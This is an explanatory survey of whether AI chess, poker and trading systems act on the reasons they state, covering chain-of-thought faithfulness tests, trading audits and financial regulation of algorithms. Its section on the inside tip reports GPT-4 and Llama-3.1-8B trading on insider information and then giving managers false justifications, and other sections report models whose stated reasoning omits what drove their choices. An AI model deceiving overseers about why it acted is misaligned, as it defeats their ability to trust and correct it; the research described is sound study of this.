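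BinProp uses the engine's verdicts. *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) describes QUEEN, a system that connects a language model to the inside of a chess network. QUEEN combines a Leela network with SmolLM3, a small language model with little or no training in chess. New connecting layers let SmolLM3 use Leela's activations for all 64 squares while it writes. QUEEN outputs an analysis, a best move, a principal variation, other promising moves and an evaluation.

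At first SmolLM3 can't interpret Leela's activations. Bhaskar and colleagues taught it with questions that a program could answer, in four stages:

1. What stands where now? For example, list the pieces on the g-file.
2. What can the pieces do now? Which of them can give check?
3. Where will the pieces stand after a given sequence of up to eight moves?
4. What will they be able to do then?

During this training they kept both original networks fixed and adjusted only the connecting layers and some new symbols for pieces and squares. By the end, the system answered 99.97 per cent of the first kind of question correctly and 96.07 per cent of the last.

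The system could now describe a board but had never written an analysis. GPT-5.6 Sol, a much larger language model from OpenAI, wrote sample explanations for 15,000 positions. The researchers kept the 8,602 in which the recommended move was legal and not a serious mistake, and trained the system on them. After this training, it played at an estimated rating of 1782.

Most of its strength came from a loop that the researchers ran seven times:

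1. The system analyses a position and proposes three moves.
2. It analyses the position after each of those moves separately.
3. If one of the three new analyses contains a serious misjudgement, the loop moves to that later position and starts again there.
4. Otherwise another language model, Qwen3.8, merges the three analyses into one explanation of the original position.
5. If the new principal variation is better than the old one at the point where they part, according to Stockfish, the explanation joins the training data.

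TD-Gammon also learned from later positions, but it passed back only a number. In QUEEN's training, the explanation of the later position becomes part of the explanation of the earlier one. If the system recognises that a candidate move will lose a knight, the merged explanation can include that as the reason to avoid the move.

QUEEN's estimated rating was 1782 after seeding, then 2024, 2187, 2346, 2539, 2434, 2559 and 2697 after the seven rounds. Each estimate comes from 32 games, four against each of eight engines, so it could easily be off by 100 points either way. That uncertainty could account for the drop in the fifth round. QUEEN may or may not match the median grandmaster on Lichess, who is rated 2730, but it is clearly stronger than the large language models in the test.

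In another version, Bhaskar and colleagues built the sample explanations without a large language model, using ready-made phrases about the terms in Stockfish's old hand-written evaluation. This version started at 2115 and reached 2497 after three rounds, when the main version was at 2346.

### Does a stronger player explain better?

Bhaskar and colleagues argue that an explanation is only as good as the move it explains, so playing strength is a prerequisite for useful explanations. This is clearly true of blunders, since a persuasive case for a losing move does harm. Whether further strength makes explanations better is another matter, and their own results suggest that it may not:

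| Model | Estimated rating | First move sound | Whole line sound | Use of chess concepts, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QUEEN | 2697 | 91.6% | 68.8% | 2.76 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2201 | 82.5% | 66.9% | 3.30 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2071 | 81.9% | 65.1% | 3.61 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1822 | 53.5% | 35.6% | 2.94 |
| C1-4B, a small chess-trained model | Lost every game | 43.2% | – | 2.16 |

The two middle columns come from 1,000 puzzles. A move counts as sound unless it lowers the expected win rate by at least 10 percentage points. QUEEN leads Gemini by nine points on the first move but by only about two on the whole line, a difference small enough to be chance. In nearly 23 per cent of the puzzles, QUEEN recommended a sound move but supported it with a line that contained a serious mistake.

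When the first move was sound, the rest of the line was also sound in 75 per cent of cases for QUEEN, 81 per cent for Gemini and 79 per cent for Sol. The comparison isn't quite fair, because QUEEN may have been right about some harder puzzles that the others missed, and longer lines offer more chances to go wrong. But there is no sign that a stronger player follows its good moves with sound lines more reliably. On 1,000 positions from ordinary games, QUEEN's first move was sound 97.1 per cent of the time, and its whole line was sound 66.6 per cent of the time.

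The last column measures whether the prose uses motifs such as forks and outposts correctly. QUEEN scored lower than Luna, which is almost 900 rating points weaker. A score of 3 means the explanation is generally correct but has serious errors about motifs, and a 2 means it consists mostly of such errors. In a sample analysis, QUEEN's text describes a black knight on f8 as still on its starting square, although Black's knights start on b8 and g8. It also lists Black's two bishops as an advantage, but White has two as well. In the training loop, Stockfish can reject a bad line, but no step rejects false descriptions like these. Bhaskar and colleagues attribute such errors to the loop, which can carry a mistaken description from one round to the next.

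GPT-5.6 Sol judged the explanations, with no human raters. Sol had also written QUEEN's first examples, and it gave its own explanations the highest score for concepts. It may have given higher scores to prose like its own, so chess players need to check the ranking. In a separate rating of how well each model chose and followed its variations, QUEEN and Sol tied at 3.51.

In *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*, Cui, Ling and Ng (2026) test written chess strategies without relying on anyone's opinion of the prose. A language model describes how to play a puzzle, a second player follows the description, and Stockfish scores the final position by the player's estimated chance of winning. Two OpenAI models, o3 and gpt-oss-120b, served as both writers and players. Without help, o3 scored 0.622 and gpt-oss-120b scored 0.195.

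| What the writer received | Writer | Score when o3 plays | Score when gpt-oss-120b plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the names of relevant concepts | o3 | 0.648 | 0.475 |
| Only the names of relevant concepts | gpt-oss-120b | 0.519 | 0.253 |
| The engine's best lines | o3 | 0.813 | 0.580 |
| The engine's best lines | gpt-oss-120b | 0.795 | 0.619 |

When the writers had only concept names, o3, the stronger player, was much more useful, partly because it added concrete moves of its own. When they had the engine's lines, the two writers were about equally useful. So a writer's playing strength matters much less when an engine has already worked out the chess than when the writer has to do it alone.

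Thirty university students took a similar test, which compared o3's text with solutions from a chess manual. When the opponent followed the expected line, the students scored 0.452 without help, 0.573 with the manual's text and 0.604 with o3's. The best possible score was 0.722. When the opponent could pick the most awkward of three replies, students scored slightly higher with the manual's text (0.531) than with o3's (0.513). These differences between the two texts' scores are small, but a human author may be better at preparing the reader for unexpected replies.

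Cui and colleagues call a description faithful if a player can recover the engine's moves from it. A text can pass this test by simply listing the moves, and the test doesn't measure whether the player can solve the next puzzle. Plans written by Fable 5 with this method scored only 0.024 on Press and Golubev's measure, which rewards ideas that carry over to other positions.

### Whether the words describe the actual decision

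Press and Golubev say that their score measures how well ideas distinguish good positions from bad ones, "not whether they reproduce the engine's internal reasoning". BinProp's motifs are reasons why a move is good, but they may not be what led Stockfish to prefer it, because BinProp never uses Stockfish's activations or weights.

QUEEN is more closely connected to a decision, because the system that writes the explanation also chooses the move. Leela's activations clearly affect that choice. When Bhaskar and colleagues replaced the activations with a written list of the pieces, the share of puzzles with a sound first move dropped from 73.9 to 9.7 per cent, measured just after the system had learned from Sol's examples. Without the four stages of questions, it dropped to 1.3 per cent.

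To check whether QUEEN was copying Leela's preferred move and attaching a justification, the researchers tested it on 1,000 positions with at least five nearly equal best moves. QUEEN chose a different move from Leela in 53.8 per cent of them. This is good evidence against copying, but it doesn't show that the reasons in the text produced the choice, since a system could pick its own move and justify it afterwards. Because the two often disagree, QUEEN's text also can't explain Leela's decisions.

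When Qwen3.8 merges three analyses for QUEEN's training examples, its instructions require it to recommend the move with the best numerical evaluation, even if the prose makes another move sound better. The text therefore has to fit a move chosen for its evaluation. It may still be accurate, because the numbers and the prose come from the same analyses, but nothing in the procedure ensures that the stated advantage is what made the evaluation high.

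A language model writes text in order, so a later sentence can't influence an earlier one. In the sample analysis, QUEEN names the queen move to c2 as best at the start of the second paragraph and only then discusses the two alternatives. The written comparison can't have led to the choice, although the network may have compared the moves internally before naming one. Researchers could test whether the sentences before the move affect it by altering them and checking whether QUEEN then recommends a different move, as others have done with chains of thought. Bhaskar and colleagues do not report such a test.

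## Whether language models act on the reasons they state

A language model that trades shares can write out its reasoning before each order, and some researchers think this makes it explainable. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2024) make this claim in *TradingAgents* about a simulated trading firm in which language models do all the jobs. Four models act as analysts, reporting on a company's accounts, the news, social media and price patterns. Another model argues for buying, one argues against, and a third picks the winning side. A trader model then proposes a trade, which a risk team and a fund manager can change.

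Xiao and colleagues argue that this system is much easier to explain than other trading networks because it communicates its decisions in natural language, and they publish the full log of one trading day as an illustration. Such a log would help an engineer find the report where a wrong figure first appeared, but it doesn't show that the written reasons determined the trade. Suppose the trader model buys a share and cites strong sales. To find out whether sales mattered, someone would have to remove the sales figures from the analysts' reports and run the decision again. If the model still buys and now cites a new product, the strong sales weren't necessary for its decision to buy.

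### Planting a hint or changing the reasoning

Researchers test a model's chain of thought, the text it writes before its answer, in two main ways. One is to plant an influence and check whether the model mentions it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes the usual procedure:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again, but begin with a line such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C", where C is a random option that the model did not choose.
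3. Keep only the cases where the model switches to C.
4. Check whether its chain of thought mentions the professor.

The third step is needed because a model's explanation can leave out a hint that didn't change its answer and still be accurate. The hint is like the position of the stockings in Nisbett and Wilson's shop, except that the researchers add it deliberately.

The same test would work for trades. Suppose a model decides to hold a share, but buys more when somebody adds a line to the prompt saying that a famous investor has bought it. If the chain of thought cites only rising sales, it leaves out what changed the decision, since the model had the same sales figures when it decided to hold.

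*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without naming the hint. In the trading example, the hint about the famous investor might lead the model to look at the sales figures again, and its reasoning about sales might then lead to the purchase. The chain of thought would be incomplete rather than false, but it still wouldn't explain why the model bought this time and held before.

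Omissions like this also matter to anyone who relies on a model's stated reasoning to catch problems. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier work that separates faithfulness from monitorability, because a model can seem faithful and still be hard to monitor if its reasoning leaves out key factors. It also reports that three reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before they answer, were substantially more faithful than their non-reasoning counterparts, though that comparison used only one type of hint.

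The other main test is to alter the chain of thought and see whether the answer changes. *RFEval* (2026) did this with twelve open-source reasoning models on 7,186 test items. It counts an output as faithful if the reasoning and the answer are consistent and changing the reasoning affects the answer. By this standard, 49.7 per cent of outputs were unfaithful. Most failed on consistency, for example because the reasoning supported one answer and the model gave another.

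Failures were most common in tasks such as maths and code, so the figure is only a rough guide to how often a poker or trading model would fail. After allowing for differences between models and tasks, *RFEval* found only a weak link between accuracy and faithfulness, which could have been due to chance. A model that plays or trades well may therefore still give reasons that had little to do with its choices.

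### Poker hands with the arithmetic written out

Some of a poker player's reasoning is easy to check because much of it is arithmetic. Equity usually means a hand's chance of winning the pot. Pot odds are the cost of a call divided by the size of the pot after the call. If the pot holds 50 chips and a call costs 10, the pot odds are 10/60, or 0.167. The call breaks even when the equity is also 0.167. With an equity of 0.42, it gains about 15 chips on average if nobody bets again.

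In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) had language models play Texas Hold'em poker against each other and measured separately whether a model's action matched its stated conclusion and whether that conclusion followed from its reasoning.

The rate at which actions contradicted conclusions depended almost entirely on how he read the conclusion:

| Model | Conclusion read from ordinary sentences | Conclusion read from a labelled line |
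|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.4% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 22.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | – | 1.4% |

For the middle column, a program searched the model's text for phrases such as "should raise". Text like "I could call here, but raising is stronger" mentions two actions, and the program often picked the wrong one. It also found no conclusion in about half of Haiku's responses. For the last column, the model had to write its decision on its own line. Most of the apparent unfaithfulness was therefore a measurement error.

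The low rates are less impressive than they look, though, because the model writes "call" on the labelled line and then only has to repeat it in a machine-readable format just below. It can do this correctly even if the reasoning above had no influence on the decision.

A harder test is whether the model's conclusion follows from its reasoning. Wang had the model write down its estimate of the equity, the pot odds, a rule and its decision. The rule was to fold if the equity was below the pot odds, raise if it was more than 0.05 above them, and otherwise call. In one hand, Haiku put the equity at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167. Under the rule, it should have raised with any equity above 0.217, but it called, explaining that the hand's "marginal strength" against several opponents didn't justify a raise.

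Haiku completed all the lines in 1,928 decisions. About 62 per cent matched the reference action, which applied the same rule to a computer's estimate of the equity. Wang could classify 653 of the mismatches. In 38 per cent of them, Haiku's estimate of the equity was badly off, and 29 per cent were close calls. In the other 33 per cent, or 218 decisions, Haiku's numbers were reasonable but it contradicted the rule it had just written. It misapplied the rule in this way in 11.3 per cent of its complete decisions, compared with 3.1 per cent for DeepSeek-Reasoner.

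In 99.5 per cent of its 218 misapplications, Haiku was too cautious, calling, checking or folding when the rule required a raise. Wang takes this as a sign that Haiku can do the comparison but lets vague doubts about the hand override it. To test this, he told the model to apply the rule mechanically and to raise even with a weak-looking hand. Misapplications fell from 13.9 to 6.8 per cent of decisions and agreement with the reference rose from 60.6 to 68.8 per cent, so Haiku could follow the rule more often than it had at first.

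The one-sidedness is weaker evidence because the rule is skewed towards raising. When nobody has bet, staying in costs nothing and the pot odds are zero, so the rule is to raise with any equity above 0.05. Good players often check weak hands in that situation. Raising is also the boldest action available, so a model that departs from an instruction to raise can only be more cautious than the rule. The 99.5 per cent figure would be more informative with a count of how often the rule required a fold or a call.

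Wang acknowledges that the rule is a simple heuristic and not optimal poker, but points out that a decision can contradict the stated rule whether or not the rule is good. However, the rule wasn't really Haiku's own, since the prompt told the model to write it down. In the hand with 0.42 equity, the remark about marginal strength may explain the call more faithfully than the rule above it. A researcher could test this by changing the hand's apparent strength while keeping the two numbers the same. The study also has a single author and covers only three models, two of them in the detailed test, so other researchers need to repeat it.

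*TriEx* (2026) also takes the reasons language models give during games and checks them against pot odds, equity and the action taken. It finds that as play becomes more complex, the reasons become less faithful and models more often seem to justify their actions afterwards. But this kind of check can confuse a mistaken reason with an unfaithful one. If a player folds because he wrongly thinks his equity is 0.10, he has made a mistake, but "my equity was too low" is still his actual reason.

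### Auditing the trades

A trade has no known correct action to compare it with, but an auditor can still check a model's report against its trading account and the information it had. *AStockArena* (Liu, Lai and colleagues, 2026) did this for 13 language models. Each model managed a simulated account of 1 million yuan and could trade ten shares listed on China's STAR Market. It made three decisions a day for 82 trading days between March and June 2026, for a total of 3,198 decisions across the 13 models. Prices and news were real, but a simulator filled every permitted order immediately at the current price.

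The audit consists of eight checks:

| Area | What should be true |
|---|---|
| Execution | The model filed a valid report |
| Execution | The trade it reported matches the change in its account |
| Execution | The order it placed matches that change |
| Execution | The simulator's response to the order matches that change |
| Evidence | The model neither invented nor distorted the material it cites, and the material doesn't contradict the trade |
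| Evidence | The report deals with the key facts available at the time |
| Account | The model's figures for its holdings, cash and profit are right |
| Account | Its successive decisions about the same share make sense together |

A program ran the execution checks. For the other checks, two of the researchers judged each case separately and settled disagreements with help from two outside finance professionals. They listed the key facts without looking at the model's report or at later prices. A typical failure would be a report that cites a company's growing revenue as the reason to buy but leaves out heavy losses described in the same document.

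The models traded at 1,070 of the decision points that Liu and colleagues audited, and 72.99 per cent of these had at least one gap. Four models show the range:

| Model | Execution gap | Evidence gap | Account gap | Any gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 5.6% | 49.1% | 0.0% | 52.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.4% | 65.0% | 8.9% | 68.3% |
| Qwen3 235B | 25.0% | 80.0% | 32.5% | 85.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.6% | 76.9% | 53.1% | 91.2% |

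A gap can be a confirmed fault or a case where the records contain too little information to check. Evidence gaps are by far the most common, and few of them could not be checked. Auditors confirmed an evidence fault at 63.36 per cent of the trading points and could not reach a verdict at another 3.36 per cent.

Claude Opus 4.5 earned 10.84 per cent, the best return of any model, with gaps at 68.3 per cent of its trading points. Buying equal amounts of the ten shares and holding them would have earned 1.66 per cent. An investor who looked only at the returns would not have known that most of the model's reports had problems. The return is also weak evidence of the quality of the decisions, because each model traded through the period only once.

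A stated reason can be faithful even if the report has a gap. The model that ignored the losses may have bought because of the revenue growth, in which case its report is faithful but its decision was poor. A report can also pass all eight checks without being faithful, because the auditors check only whether the evidence supports the trade, not whether it led to the trade.

Liu and colleagues also recalculated each account without the trades that had evidence gaps. The average return of the 12 models that traded rose by 8.86 percentage points. But deleting the same number of purchases and sales at random also raised it, by about 5.3 points on average. The gain from removing the trades with gaps was within the range that random deletion produced, so much of it may have come from trading less. Removing those trades did beat almost all the random deletions on three measures that adjust returns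 for risk. However, the recalculation uses past trades, and the models might have made different decisions later if someone had blocked the earlier ones.

The newer models in the study describe their trades more accurately but still leave out evidence. Liu and colleagues later ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol on the same historical data. It had no execution or account gaps at its 96 trading points, but it had evidence gaps at 41. Deleting those trades would have raised its return from 4.85 to 38.28 per cent. This result comes from one account on old data, which may have been in the model's training data. In a separate test on ten past decisions, OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, had evidence gaps in two.

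### What models mention when they trade

Other studies look for patterns in the reasons that models state. Yu, Li and You (2025), in *LiveTradeBench*, ran 21 language models for 50 trading days on current prices of US shares and of contracts on Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. They had another language model label each written rationale by whether it mentioned news, past prices or the trading model's holdings. News came up most often, followed by past prices.

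These counts show what the models write about, but a model could mention the news every day and still choose its portfolio from prices alone. A researcher could test this by giving the model the same prices without the news, or with yesterday's news, and measuring how much the portfolio changes.

Yu and colleagues tested whether the timing of decisions matters by calculating what each model would have earned if it had held its portfolio from several days earlier. On Polymarket, the delay lowered returns by about 2 per cent. For shares, a two-day delay made almost no difference, though longer delays lowered returns somewhat. The researchers conclude that the models respond to current information and aren't guessing at random. This is reasonable evidence that something recent affects the decisions, at least on Polymarket, but that could be the news, the prices or both.

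*Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) compares models' written plans with their actual orders in simulated markets. Models whose plans expressed an intention to buy were more likely to place buy orders, a relationship far too strong to be chance (t-statistics above 37). The paper concludes that the reasoning translates directly into trading. The plans help predict the orders, but this doesn't prove that they cause them. The correlation would be just as strong if a model decided to buy as soon as it received the prices and then wrote a plan to match. Altering the plan before the model places its order would distinguish the two explanations.

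Another approach is to grade the reasoning. *Multi-Agent Debate for Explainable Trading* (2026) includes instructions for scoring a debate between trading models on its logic, evidence, treatment of alternatives and causal claims. Two or three failures, such as contradictions or unsupported claims, typically cap the score at 0.55, and four or more cap it at 0.40. These scores could help identify poor arguments, but they measure how plausible the reasoning is, not whether the models acted on it.

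### Good reasons that don't add up

Even when each reason is sensible, the reasons together may not justify the portfolio. Xue (2026), in *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents*, asked GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to divide an account among 51 US stocks every hour. Two of these, GOOGL and GOOG, are different classes of shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, and their prices had a correlation of 0.994.

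At one point GPT-5.5 proposed putting 160 per cent of the account's value into the pair. It gave recent price rises as the reason and treated each share as a separate opportunity. A risk program cut the combined position to 9.5 per cent. An explanation of the trade has to include both the model's rationale, which may explain why it chose the shares, and the risk program, which determined the size of the final position. In the earlier example of a trading system, an industry limit similarly determined the size of the purchase.

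Xue also looked for warning signs in the models' written plans. He converted each plan into a list of numbers representing its wording and compared the plans over time. The plans usually became more alike in the few decisions before a large loss. This happened in 85 per cent of the 80 periods he examined with one way of converting the text, and in 97.5 per cent with another.

These measurements are of the text, not the trading models' activations, even though the title uses the word "representation". The models' owners don't make the activations available, so Xue fed the plans into a small open model and recorded its activations. Those show how the small model processes the text, but they can't show what led GPT-5.5 to a trade, whereas changing Leela's activations showed what led it to a move.

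One of his experiments comes closer to a test of causes. He asked three models for portfolio weights without a rationale, and checked whether the weights could still distinguish decisions made before a large loss from normal ones. Classifying decisions by their weights was correct 86 per cent of the time for GPT-5.5, but only 64 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 59 per cent for Gemini, where guessing would be correct 50 per cent of the time. GPT-5.5's decisions may therefore contain a warning sign themselves, while for the other two models the sign was mostly in the prose. These results are tentative because the test used a single run of 52 weekly decisions for each model.

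In another experiment, Xue gave the models a false report that they had repeatedly broken risk limits. All three then planned to hold smaller positions late in the run than when the reports were accurate. The reduction was 3.5% of the account's value for GPT-5.5, 10.0% for Claude and 13.5% for Gemini. GPT-5.5's reduction could easily be due to chance. A researcher could extend this into a full faithfulness test by checking whether each model's rationale gives the report as its reason for the smaller positions.

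### The inside tip

The best-known case of a trading model giving a false reason is a 2023 experiment by Scheurer and colleagues, in which the model had a motive to hide the real one. GPT-4 played an investment manager in a simulated market and received an inside tip, which traders may not legally use. The prompt warned that management would be unhappy if anyone discovered that the model had used such information. According to *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), GPT-4 traded on the tip more often than not. When asked about the trade, it gave a different justification more than 80 per cent of the time.

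*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) argues that GPT-4 may have been continuing a story that the researchers had set up, and that the experiment doesn't show the model had its own aim to deceive. The paper points out that the prompt never told the model to lie, but did supply its role, its goal and the pressure to perform. How often the model used the tip also changed substantially when the instructions strongly discouraged insider trading instead of encouraging profit.

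This is a fair objection to claims about what GPT-4 wanted. It matters less to someone who has to rely on the model's report, because the report gives a false reason either way. But the rates come from one model and one set of prompts, and the 80 per cent figure covers only runs in which GPT-4 had already used the tip, not all trades.

*When Agents Collude* (2026) reproduces a similar case with Llama-3.1-8B, a small model released by Meta in 2024. In its private reasoning, the model recommended buying before the news became public and noted that it could not mention the tip in its report. It then told its manager that "further market analysis" had revealed a change in the company's fundamentals. When the manager asked whether it had known in advance, it attributed the profit to luck. A single transcript can't show how often this happens, and Llama-3.1-8B is much weaker than the models that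 trade in AStockArena, so its behavior is weak evidence of what they would do.

The private reasoning in that transcript included the real reason, but a model may not always write it down. An investigator with only the report could still rerun the decision without the tip. If the model no longer bought the shares, the tip must have made the difference, whatever the model wrote about fundamentals in its report.

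## What supervisors of automated trading ask for in place of reasons

An investigator can rerun a trade without the inside tip only if somebody has kept the model and all its inputs. Financial regulators have mostly asked firms for tests, records and limits on orders rather than reasons for their trades. They developed these rules for programs that people had written line by line. After two well-known market failures, investigators could work out what such programs had done.

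### Two failures with readable rules

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the main US share indices, already down more than 4 per cent, fell another 5 to 6 per cent within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The official explanation came almost five months later in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and its counterpart for futures markets, the CFTC. The executive summary, reprinted in Can Turtles Fly's *Flash Crash report released* (2010), says that many of the almost 8,000 shares and funds traded that day suffered similar falls and reversals.

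At 2:32 p.m. a mutual-fund company had started a program to sell 75,000 stock-index futures contracts, worth more than $4 billion. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the program sold at a rate of 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010) explains that this was dangerous because the program's own sales raised the volume, which made it sell faster.

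A simplified calculation shows when such a rule makes the program's sales keep growing. Suppose fast traders buy the contracts and resell them to each other, so that each contract the program sells changes hands k times within the minute. That adds k to the volume, so the program sells 0.09k more contracts in the next minute. If k is 5, each round of extra selling is less than half the size of the last, and the extra selling dies out. If k is above 11.1, each round is larger than the last, even if nobody else wants to sell.

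The rule faithfully explains why the program kept selling as prices collapsed, because the rule took account of volume and ignored price. People disagreed about the separate question of whether the program caused the crash. The report's title page notes that the two commissions took no view on their staffs' findings. In the statement *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) said there was "no one culprit" and also blamed bad economic news from Europe and a shortage of buyers. The exchange that ran the futures market objected that the order was a genuine hedge and only a small part of the trading. In 2015 US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with manipulating the same market that day by placing large orders that he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty the following year.

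Supervisors spent much of their effort finding out who had traded. The SEC could already work this out, but Global Trading's *SEC Large Trader Identification Proposal* describes the process as slow. The SEC's *Large Trader Reporting* (2011) gave it faster access to data on the most active traders. These data can show who sold and when, but not why their programs sold.

The second failure happened at Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012, 45 minutes of unintended trading cost it more than $460 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the loss back through nine years of small decisions:

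1. Knight's order router split each incoming order, the parent, into smaller child orders. An old function called Power Peg stopped sending child orders when a counter showed that the parent was complete.
2. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the software and didn't test Power Peg again.
3. In July 2012 Knight installed new code that was meant to replace Power Peg and reused its on-switch. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked his work.
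4. On 1 August, orders with the switch on reached that server and started Power Peg, which now had no counter. It kept sending child orders after the parents were complete.

The router produced 4 million trades from 212 parent orders, or about 19,000 per order. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and $3.15 billion of short positions.

Knight's staff had access to all of this code, but they didn't find the explanation in time. Before the market opened, an internal system sent 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled", and nobody acted on them. During trading, the staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. This was a natural thing to try, since that code was the most recent change, but it started Power Peg on those servers as well.

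A limit could have stopped the trading even if nobody could explain it. The unwanted shares piled up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected that limit to anything that could block orders.

If a neural network had sold the 75,000 contracts, investigators would have found weights instead of a 9 per cent rule. They could still have run the network on the recorded data, first holding the volume steady and then the price, to find out which one drove the selling. But they would have needed the exact version that had traded, and a firm that retrains its model every night may not have kept it. A learned model also wouldn't protect a firm from a failure like Knight's, where the fault was in the software that carried out the decisions.

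### What EU law requires

The main EU rules are Article 17 of the MiFID II directive and a more detailed regulation, RTS 6. They apply when a computer sets any detail of an order, such as its timing, price or size, even if a person approves the order first. They don't cover a program that only alerts a trader to an opportunity, as long as the trade isn't executed by an algorithm either. A language model that only recommends a share could therefore be exempt, but the rules apply if it also chooses how many to buy.

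On 26 February 2026 the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the national supervisors, published guidance on these rules. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) describes the main duties:

| Area | What a firm must do |
|---|---|
| Testing | Test each algorithm before use and after every material change, and check that systems can handle twice the peak volume of the past six months |
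| Records | Approve, time-stamp and record every material change |
| Self-assessment | Review its algorithms, controls and compliance every year, with approval from senior management |
| Pre-trade controls | Automatically block orders that exceed limits on price, value or volume, and cap messages and repeated executions |
| Understanding | Make sure compliance staff have at least a general understanding of how the algorithms work and stay in contact with people who know the details |

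Firms can meet most of these duties without knowing why an algorithm chose a trade. The last one comes closest to requiring that knowledge, and ESMA extends it to AI. Neither MiFID II nor RTS 6 specifically addresses AI, but ESMA reasons that if compliance staff must understand the algorithms, the algorithms "should be explainable". It adds that firms must be able to explain adequately how AI affects their algorithms' decisions.

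ESMA doesn't specify there what would count as an adequate explanation. A ranking of the most important signals might give compliance staff a general understanding of a model, but it might also assign importance to a signal the model never used, as conditional Shapley values can. The requirement concerns how an algorithm works in general, so a firm could meet it without being able to explain any single trade.

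In its briefing, ESMA lists retraining among the changes after which a firm should consider testing a model again, and warns that many small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. A firm that follows this advice would at least have a dated record of its model's versions, which investigators could use to identify which version made a given trade.

ESMA gives the most detail on pre-trade controls, which it reviewed with national supervisors in 2024, after a flash crash in the Nordic markets in 2022. Most firms had controls, but their practices differed and were not always robust. ESMA says firms must have hard blocks, and it strongly recommends soft blocks. Suppose a firm sets a hard block at $1 million per order and a soft block at $800,000. An order for $900,000 sets off an alert, but the trader can confirm the order, preferably by entering the details again.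 The system stops an order for $1.2 million, and the trader may not split it into two orders of $600,000 to get around the block. The risk and compliance departments must be involved in changing the hard limit.

ESMA also expects firms to limit the volume and value of both parent and child orders, because a series of small orders can add up to a huge one. Knight's loss shows why a firm also needs the cap on repeated executions, since Knight's parent orders were small and each child order could have passed a size limit.

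The law firm Macfarlanes' *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence ESMA supervisory briefing* describes ESMA's briefing as setting out what supervisors expect, including that firms consider AI in their annual self-assessments. The briefing is not binding, and firms don't have to explain why they depart from it, but MiFID II and RTS 6 are binding.

The EU's AI Act adds little for now, because its strictest duties for permitted systems apply to uses on its high-risk list, which does not include algorithmic trading. The financial uses on the list, such as credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance, affect individuals directly. ESMA notes that the list is subject to annual review, and that a trading system may still have transparency duties if it interacts directly with people.

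### The United States and the United Kingdom

In the US, the SEC adopted rule 15c3-5 six months after the 2010 crash. Under the rule, brokers with direct access to the markets must have controls that block duplicate orders, orders with an erroneous price or size, and orders above preset credit or capital limits. Brokers must review these controls every year, and their chief executives must certify that the controls comply with the rule. Knight was the first firm to face enforcement under the rule and paid $12 million to settle, according to the SEC (2013).

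None of these provisions requires a broker to explain why a program chose a trade. The SEC's case against Knight was that it lacked adequate controls, and the case would have been much the same if a neural network had sent the orders. The certification also guaranteed little. Knight's chief executive had signed one five months earlier, but it stated only that the firm had "processes" to comply, a mistake he didn't notice. The firm's reviews had mostly checked whether existing controls worked, not whether any were missing.

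The UK kept its own version of RTS 6 when it left the EU. In May 2023, the Prudential Regulation Authority added principles for banks on managing the risks of models. The principles define explainability as how well people can understand a model's workings in non-technical terms. They treat a lack of it as one of the things that make a model complex, and a bank must manage a complex model more strictly. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, half of the firms said they only partly understood the AI they used because it came from other companies.

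### When a bank can't explain its model

Bank supervisors have gone further than market supervisors in asking firms to understand their models. Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025), in *Managing explanations*, a paper from the Financial Stability Institute at the Bank for International Settlements, compared guidance from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the UK and the US. Few of the documents mention explainability, but many of their demands assume it:

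- Directors and senior managers should understand models well enough to challenge them, which is difficult with a deep network.
- Independent reviewers should confirm that a model is conceptually sound. If another company supplies the model, it may refuse to reveal how it works or what data it trained on.
- Firms should follow a set procedure when a model changes. It's unclear what counts as a change when a model updates itself with new data.

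Guidance also tells firms to apply the rules more strictly to riskier models, and an unexplained model in an important job will usually be rated high-risk. So the models that are hardest to explain face the strongest demands for explanation, which Pérez-Cruz and colleagues call somewhat ironic. For models that firms buy from others, the UAE's guidance treats any that the firm doesn't fully understand as unfit for use, whereas the US guidance allows firms to rely more on sensitivity tests and comparisons with other models.

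Requiring firms to use explanation methods such as SHAP only partly solves the problem. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn that the explanations can misrepresent how the model reached its decision and can change sharply after a small change in the data.

They propose that supervisors openly accept a trade-off between explainability and performance. A firm would first have to justify a complex model by showing how much better it performs than simpler ones across varied scenarios. If it is "unambiguously and significantly better", the supervisor could allow it even though it falls somewhat short of the usual standard of explanation. In return, the firm would test the model's stability often, monitor its outputs, strengthen human oversight and install circuit breakers that halt it in extreme conditions. For models that determine how much capital a bank must hold, supervisors could restrict the model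 to certain kinds of risk or set a minimum for its results.

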